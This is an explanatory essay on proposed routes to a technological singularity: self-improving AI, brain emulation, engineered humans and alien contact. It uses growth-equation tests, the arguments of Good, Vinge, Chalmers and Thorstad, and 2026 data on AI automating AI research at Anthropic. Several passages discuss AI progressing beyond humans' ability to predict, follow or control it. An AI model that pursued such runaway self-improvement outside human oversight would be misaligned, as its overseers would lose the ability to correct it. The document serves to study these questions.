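# Routes to a technological singularity: self-improving AI, brain emulation, engineered humans and contact with aliens

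## What a technological singularity would be, and which routes have been proposed

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology advances too fast for humans to predict or control. Most people who expect one think it will come from minds more capable than human minds. Human brains have done all the inventing so far, so their abilities have limited the pace of invention. A technology that produced better inventors would lift that limit, and those inventors could then develop technology that produced even better ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the best-known candidate. Other proposals involve human brains run on computers, people with engineered genes or implants, and knowledge or machines received from aliens.

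### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

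That single sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam reports the subject of a conversation without saying who put it in those words, and in a letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the first draft of the article in haste. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, also points out that the remark doesn't mention superhuman minds and that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, describes a different crisis: industry had always had new territory to expand into, but was now running out of room on Earth.

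The argument about minds comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, though it had forerunners. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it back through a 1959 paper of Good's to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip people once they had begun to think. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that Good expected an "explosive" development in science, by which he meant only that science would advance far faster than ever before.

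The widely cited version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argues, the machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit that condition. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ends his quotation just before it in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009).

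Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and this is the weak point of his argument. A machine that designs better than any human will presumably produce a better second machine, but the third improvement may be smaller or slower than the second, because the design problem may get harder faster than the designers get cleverer. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good wondered whether a brain above a certain size might run into insurmountable problems of organisation, as firms and countries do, though he doubted it. Researchers today call the process recursive self-improvement, meaning that an AI system improves the methods that produce AI systems, including itself. They also distinguish several forms of it. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for instance, separates an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs better chip technology, and from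 one that needs better chip production as well. In 1962 Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that it would arrive within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name and much of its audience. In a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 he listed four means by which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

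- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge argues that once such intelligence drives progress, that progress will include creating still more intelligent entities, in even less time. He compares this to evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, over generations, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap between themselves and us like the one between us and other animals.

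Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for saying for thirty years that success was thirty years away, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030". As of late 2026, about four years of that window remain. Vinge based the estimate almost entirely on the trend in computer hardware, and he acknowledged that it could be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If the minority was right, the computers of the time could have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that hardware progress would then begin to flatten early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work, and there would be no runaway.

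Vinge also distinguished two ways of being superhuman. Weak superhumanity is a mind no better than a human one that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year in about half a minute, and some nineteen thousand years in a week. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, which speed alone would not produce. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed might get through a thousand years of dog life without one human insight. He thought that most speculation pictures the weak kind, but that the strong kind is the better guide to what would come after the singularity. Both kinds matter for judging the routes. A fast human-like mind could do centuries of thinking in days, although its experiments would still take as long as chemistry or construction takes. A copied human brain would be superhuman only in the weak sense, at least at first. A machine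 designed from scratch, or a person with a reworked brain, might be superhuman in the strong sense.

### Three senses of one word

Writers have since used "singularity" in many senses. Sandberg counts nine and, crediting the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the grouping, finds three main groups among them: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field), and a horizon past which prediction fails.

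The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" in the sense of accelerating change. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins by observing that each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He argues that success also attracts money and people, which makes the exponent grow, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. His best evidence is a plot of the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. The doubling time for this measure falls from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one, even though the underlying hardware changed several times.

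Kurzweil extends his argument from computing to technical progress in general, whose rate he takes to double every decade. A hundred years' worth of progress at the pace of 2001 should then take 25 years, and the twenty-first century should hold about 20,000 years' worth. These figures are correct if each decade is given the rate it reaches at its end: ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make 100. If the rate doubles smoothly, the first 25 years hold about 67 years' worth and the century a little under 15,000. A larger problem is that progress, unlike computing speed per dollar, has no unit. Kurzweil measures it by the time between paradigm shifts, so the result depends on which events one counts as shifts and how finely one divides the recent past. Extending the trend from computing to all technology is therefore much less secure than the computing trend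 itself.

Kurzweil says that growth rates stay finite, with no mathematical discontinuity. In his account, the growth curve looks vertical only to people who have not been enhanced, and he expects people to keep up by merging with their machines.

In Good's explosion, by contrast, the curve changes abruptly when something other than people takes over the research, which until then has moved at human speed. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction: if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential.

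Vinge chose the word "singularity" for the horizon sense, a point beyond which prediction fails. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explains that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and nothing need become infinite there. In physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. A singularity in this sense therefore avoids the common objection that it is impossible because it requires infinite progress, and Sandberg finds hardly anyone who holds the infinite version. In Yudkowsky's strong form of the claim that prediction would fail, knowing where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue, so nobody can know what a superhuman mind will do without being as clever as it is. But a spectator who cannot name a single move in advance can still predict, with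 some confidence, that the computer will win. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that people would lose the ability to foresee the steps, which is most of what supervision consists of.

The three ideas are compatible in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky argues that their strong forms contradict each other. Anyone who extends today's computing curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like assumes that the new minds will not speed up the curve, contrary to Good, and that people can predict what happens after those minds arrive, contrary to Vinge. Kurzweil does something close to this, and says that humans can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

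From here on, "technological singularity" means an outcome in which humans can no longer predict or control technical progress, which is closest to Vinge's sense. "Intelligence explosion" keeps Good's meaning and refers to one mechanism that could cause that outcome. Accelerating change is a trend that can continue for a long time without any loss of control.

What counts as a singularity depends on the definition. Under Kurzweil's, a person can announce the singularity without pointing to any new event. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did roughly that in July 2026, when he said the singularity was now here but described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Under Good's definition, knowledge given to us by aliens would never qualify, however disruptive it was, because it need not feed back into making better minds. It would qualify under a definition based on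 outcomes if people could no longer follow or steer the consequences. A real feedback loop might not qualify if each cycle took a human generation, since a society could watch the results and adjust before the next. Judging a route therefore means asking whether anyone can build its first step, whether the gain feeds back strongly enough, how long one cycle takes, and what people could still see, correct or stop.

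### How the list of routes grew

Good had already described a second route in 1962. He wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for an explosive development would be "specially bred men and women". He thought a ceiling was unlikely, and added that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses worked on the problem. So from very early on, the biological route was proposed partly as a way to reach more intelligent machines.

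Vinge grouped two of his four means, the networks and the interfaces, under the name Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. The term now covers any improvement of people's own abilities through biology, implants or tools, as opposed to building a separate machine mind. In 2005 he kept the original four means and added computing spread finely through very many small devices. He also distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than a hundred hours.

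The alien routes appear in *Re: Paths to the Singularity* (2000), Robert Bradbury's post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Another member had asked what other paths there might be, and Bradbury listed eight. Two are AI, either designed or self-evolved. Others are nanotechnology, biotechnology, and a growing population or economy that keeps producing more scientists and engineers. One is the stock market "going ballistic". The two alien routes involve superintelligences that already exist: either they take pity on us and share their know-how, or we discover them and rush to build up our defences. Bradbury was half joking and presented the eight as a menu. He gave no argument for any of them, so the post is not evidence that the alien routes would work.

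The two also differ in who does the inventing. With a gift, the technology has already been invented when people first hear of it, and no loop has to start on Earth. Human engineers do the work in a build-up, and the discovery provides only the motive and the money.

Several of Bradbury's other items are powerful technologies but not new sources of invention. Academic definitions are equally broad. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) names robotics and nanotechnology alongside AI and genetic engineering as things that may lead to a singularity. Vinge gives a reason to prefer a narrower definition. He says that without superhuman minds, technology would produce riches that nobody could properly absorb. Even with a nanotechnological factory that might build anything, somebody would still have to think of what to build.

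Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, is stricter in the same way, and his list includes neither networks nor aliens. Three of his five paths are ways to make an AI: borrow the brain's working principles without its biological detail, derive a solution mathematically from first principles, or use enormous computing power (to run genetic algorithms, for example) in place of insight. He prefers the mathematical path because it would force the builders to understand what they were building, and he distrusts the other two because they could succeed without that understanding. The fourth path is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. He says it needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. The fifth is to enhance human biology first. Like Good, Bostrom treats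 this as an indirect route to machine superintelligence, because smarter people would do better computer science and so build it sooner, though perhaps more competently.

The table keeps the proposals that name something able to do the inventing.

| Route | Who lists it | What would do the inventing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Good, Vinge, Bradbury, Bostrom | AI systems that design their own successors |
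| Whole brain emulation | Bostrom | Copies of particular human minds, run on computers and perhaps much faster than the originals |
| Engineered humans | Good, Vinge, Bostrom | People with greater natural ability than anyone before them |
| Brain implants and human-machine teams | Vinge | People joined so closely to computers that the pair thinks as one |
| Networks that "wake up" | Vinge | A computer network and its users, acting as a single mind |
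| Alien gift of know-how | Bradbury | Alien minds, which have finished the work already |
| Defence build-up after discovery | Bradbury | Human scientists and engineers, spurred by a perceived threat |

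## How to test whether a route could produce runaway progress

Four questions distinguish a route that could produce runaway progress from one that would only produce a powerful technology:

1. Can anyone build the first step?
2. Does the gain feed back strongly enough into making the next gain?
3. How long does one cycle take?
4. What could people still see, correct or stop?

A route needs a good answer to each of the first three questions. If nobody can take the first step, the loop never starts. If each gain does little to bring about the next, the first step leads to only a few smaller improvements. If each cycle takes as long as a human generation, people have time to react even to a strong loop.

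Runaway progress is possible whatever the answer to the fourth question, but that answer determines how much control people would lose and whether anyone could interrupt the loop.

Because a route has to pass three tests in a row, its overall chance is lower than its chance on any one of them. Someone who gives it even odds on each, supposing that it has passed the one before, arrives at one in eight. (Having several routes raises the total, though less if they would all fail for the same reason.)

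Knowledge from aliens doesn't fit this test well, because the aliens would have done the inventing before anyone on Earth learned of it. For this route, the second question becomes whether a single jump in knowledge would be large enough to put events beyond human control, and the third becomes how long people would need to put that knowledge to use.

### The growth test

The second question has a mathematical form. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

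dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is capability, a measure of how good the technology is, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is research effort, and c is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly research effort affects that speed. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, and at 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a given effort always produces the same percentage improvement, while at β = 1 that percentage halves each time capability doubles.

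As long as people do the research, E depends on budgets and recruitment, whatever A is doing. The loop closes when the technology supplies its own research effort. In the simplest case effort is proportional to capability, so with suitable units E = A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as capability rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the rate falls.

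Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research: the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The first equation shows where that meaning comes from. Its solution is that A^β grows in step with the accumulated total of E^λ. Twice the effort at every moment therefore multiplies A^β by 2^λ, and A itself by 2^(λ/β), once the starting level is too small to matter. This also lets people estimate r before any loop exists. In a field where effort and capability have both grown at steady rates, r is the second rate divided by the first. (For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty.)

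To see how r affects the pace of progress, suppose that β = 1 and the first doubling of capability takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 87 per cent as long at r = 1.2 and 115 per cent as long at r = 0.8.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | Ever shorter doublings, with infinite capability at 7.7 years |
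| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | One doubling a year |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years | Ever longer doublings, without a final ceiling |

Ten doublings multiply the starting level by about a thousand, and all three cases reach that point. The threshold at r = 1 matters less in the short run than its fame suggests, since the ten doublings take 9.7 years at r = 1.01 and 10.3 years at r = 0.99. The length of the first cycle can easily matter more than r over such a span, so the third question needs a separate answer. A loop with r = 0.8 whose first doubling takes a month completes all ten in 20 months. A loop with r = 1.2 whose first doubling takes 25 years, about a human generation, needs 145 years.

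Chan and colleagues defend the step from the first equation to the second, E = A, for two cases. If software improves by needing less computing power, the same computers can run proportionally more automated researchers, so effort rises in step with capability. If it improves by becoming cleverer, the step assumes that extra cleverness is equivalent to a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable. That assumption could err in either direction, since it may be that no number of mediocre researchers adds up to one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models each kind of gain with its own returns, and growth accelerates only if both are above 1. In that model, running copies of a limited mind on ever less computing power would not produce an explosion.

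A simple way to relax the assumption is to let effort rise as a power of capability, E = A^φ (phi). Progress then accelerates if φ · r > 1. If doubling capability multiplies effective effort by only 1.4, φ is about a half, so r has to exceed 2.

This test does not depend on a particular level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress becomes self-amplifying when the gain that returns to research outweighs the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems, and that the delay between a research result and its use affects when this happens. A system well below human level in most respects could meet this condition if it were good at the right kind of research, while a highly intelligent system could fall short if the research had become very hard.

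### What stops the curve

At r = 1.2 the equation gives infinite capability after 7.7 years. After 43 doublings, capability has grown nearly nine-trillion-fold, each further doubling takes less than a day, and the infinitely many that remain take about a week in total. No real process does this, because real processes need energy and materials, and some of their steps take a fixed time. Chan and colleagues add that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast, so r must at some point drop below 1. They also warn that economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year.

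These obstacles have different effects. Suppose first that no doubling can take less than three months, because each one needs an experiment of that length. Chan and colleagues put the largest AI training runs at three months or more. In the r = 1.2 example, this limit doesn't affect the first ten doublings. After that, capability doubles every three months, growing sixteenfold a year, for as long as the other conditions hold. Capability no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but people living through this growth would hardly notice the difference.

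A fixed supply of something essential hinders runaway progress more than a slow step does. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers a case where research needs both thinking and computing power, and more of one does little without more of the other. If computing power is fixed, adding automated researchers eventually stops increasing useful effort, and the feedback loop weakens. With β = 1 in the equation, capability then rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. The test for any route is therefore whether a slow step only takes time or whether something essential runs short.

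In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad describes both kinds of obstacle in the chip industry. Denser chips need more energy through the same area, so they risk overheating. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad also gives a cautionary example of a fitted curve. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if this kind of growth continued. The actual figure in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

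Even with a ceiling, a loop could produce a singularity if enough doublings fit beneath it. A loop that stalls after three doublings leaves an eightfold improvement, but one that stalls after twenty leaves a millionfold improvement and has probably passed the point where people could follow it.

### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to set out I. J. Good's reasoning so carefully that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

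1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest, or a ban.

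Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and that unguided evolution has already produced human intelligence. He gives the emulation argument more weight because evolution may have needed a lot of luck.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Nearly every program could be improved, and so could most learning algorithms. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, at least without genetic engineering. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind. He thinks emulations could still speed up the search for an extendible method, by running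 on fast hardware or by helping researchers understand how thinking works.

Good's explosion depends on the third premise. If each system can make another that exceeds it by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeds its creator, then enough steps will reach AI++. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that the thesis could fail if the gains shrink. A 10 per cent gain might allow only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

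Anyone who doubts that "intelligence" is a single measurable thing can apply the argument to another ability. That ability must amplify itself, such as skill at programming, and be linked to the abilities people care about, such as skill at science. The link is also an assumption, and without it a runaway in programming skill would be a strange and much smaller event.

The argument also gives little indication of speed. A constant percentage gain per generation produces exponential growth if generations take equal time, and an explosion only if they get shorter. Chalmers therefore treats the "speed explosion" as a separate idea, which he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later abandoned, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time. Once the designers run on the computers, the doublings take two years,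 then one, then six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. In the growth equation, this means λ = 1 and β = 0. Each doubling takes as much thinking as the last, so ideas never get harder to find, a condition that hasn't held for long in any field of research.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a useful test of Good's argument. A superteacher would be one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teachers also train teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" should follow, but hardly anyone expects one. Perhaps nobody can train the first superteacher. Even if someone could, a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of pupils' brains limits how far the process can go. The form of Good's argument is therefore not enough to establish an explosion.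 Anyone who relies on it must also show that machine design differs from teaching in these respects.

### McDermott's objection from complexity

The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued against extendible methods using computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. The hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, include many routing and scheduling problems, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which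 would mean that P ≠ NP.

The result depends on what McDermott counts as extendible. In his formal version, the program produced at each step must solve in polynomial time every solvable problem in an NP-complete class, up to a size that grows with the number of steps. An intelligence explosion requires much less, because the machines only have to outperform humans by a vast margin, and humans don't solve every problem in such a class either. A delivery firm plans good routes for its vans without proving that no shorter ones exist. So P ≠ NP may well be true without ruling out an explosion. Complexity could still slow one down if building better minds means solving design problems that get steeply harder. Each improvement would then take more work than the last, which means a large β and a low r in the growth test.

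In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers two further objections from McDermott. The first is that ever smaller gains may converge to a limit. Chalmers replies that he defined each step as a gain of at least δ, so the steps in his argument cannot shrink below that size. This answers only the formal point, because it remains open whether machines could keep making gains that large. The second objection is that no method can be extended for ever. Chalmers replies that a small extension is enough, because his argument uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expects cleverer systems to find new methods.

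He also argues that even if human thinking were close to the best possible, machines could still be much faster and more numerous than people. A system that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would be far beyond us even if its way of thinking were no better than ours. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. It avoids most worries about the upper limits of intelligence, but the system would still have to wait for physical experiments.

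Chalmers acknowledges that after these exchanges the case depends on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper focused on it.

### Thorstad's case that returns diminish

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that growth would then keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that deserves little credence until its defenders provide extraordinary evidence. To show how much growth the claim can involve, he cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

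Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as it advances, like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014 the chip industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

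Thorstad also finds Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis very thin. Chalmers had observed that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and the example can't support a claim about a long series of generations.

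The argument about fishing is less damaging than it looks, because the growth test already accounts for diminishing returns through β. Progress can still accelerate if effort grows fast enough to make up for them. In Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor counts, which makes r about 5. The industry's effort included money for equipment as well as researchers, and a loop that added only researchers would have a lower r. Still, falling research productivity does not by itself show that r is below 1.

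But transistors don't design chips by themselves, so another of Thorstad's arguments is stronger. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad reports that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If design ability followed the same pattern, φ in the relaxed growth test would shrink towards zero, and even r = 5 would not be enough.

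How serious this problem is depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic: every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noted that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially, and one has since appeared. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Chan and colleagues, this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The people and money devoted to AI also grew rapidly over those years, so the trend does not prove a closed loop, but it does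 weaken the claim that performance always grows slowly while inputs grow rapidly. When an improvement makes the same system cheaper to run, the number of AI workers a given budget can support rises in proportion, however intelligence is measured.

Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. That rules out a takeoff in hours for any research with a slow part that can't be sped up. But research at ten times the present speed would still cover a decade's progress in a year, and few legislatures could keep up with that. Whether such a case counts against a singularity depends on how the word is defined. Thorstad disputes a singularity in which long, unbroken acceleration produces a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. The draft paper *Rebooting the Singularity*, which defends the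 hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, defines it more modestly, as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. People could lose the ability to predict and control technology somewhere between the two, so a route could lead to that loss well short of AI++ if a few doublings came quickly enough.

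## AI that improves AI: how the loop would work and how far it has got

Self-improving AI is the only one of the proposed routes that people have started down. At the companies that build the largest models, AI systems now write most of the code and run many of the experiments behind the next model. People still decide what is worth trying, and it is unclear whether AI helps them enough to make progress self-sustaining.

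### The software loop

Building a large AI model takes computing power, or compute, and methods for turning it into ability. The methods include the model's design, the training procedure, the choice of training data and ways of getting more out of a finished model. Researchers improve them mostly by trial and error. Somebody has an idea, writes code to test it on a small model, runs the test and interprets the result. If the idea works, the team builds it into the training of the next large model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure at any one of these steps can hold up the rest.

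*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of AI methods by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when models need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. A loop forms when models help with this research. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model then does more of the research into better methods. Forethought calls this the software feedback loop. It can run on chips a company already has, so it doesn't have to wait for a new factory.

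Much of the loop's appeal is the number of researchers it could supply. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, suggests that fewer than a hundred top people may be behind the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. But the copies and their experiments would all need chips to run on.

### How much of the work AI already does

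The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

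In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The estimates shrink as the measure gets closer to actual progress, from eightfold for lines of code to fourfold for a person's output and less than twofold for the research as a whole.

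Claude has improved most at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test is useful for comparing models with each other and with people, but the figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't mean that real training would run 52 times faster.

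Fewer improvements remain to be found in code that people have already worked on. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks without being prompted at each step) tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. People who had contributed to the competition estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their returns fell much faster than people's, and they had more or less stopped finding improvements after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run. Another group, Prime Intellect, reports that its agents beat a human baseline on the same kind of task.

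Anthropic also gave Claude agents more freedom in a project published in April 2026. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Their task was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

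A model's choice of next step in a messy investigation is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 per cent of the time. The best model of November 2025 scored 51 per cent. Choosing moments where the human had gone wrong favoured the models. In 127 other moments where the human's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

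In September 2026 Anthropic tried to put all this on one scale, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

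A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level of independence. One obvious worry is that Claude models are grading work done by Claude models. The index also measures only how independently Claude works, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude leads a task that then waits a month for a training run, the index rises even though the wait is no shorter.

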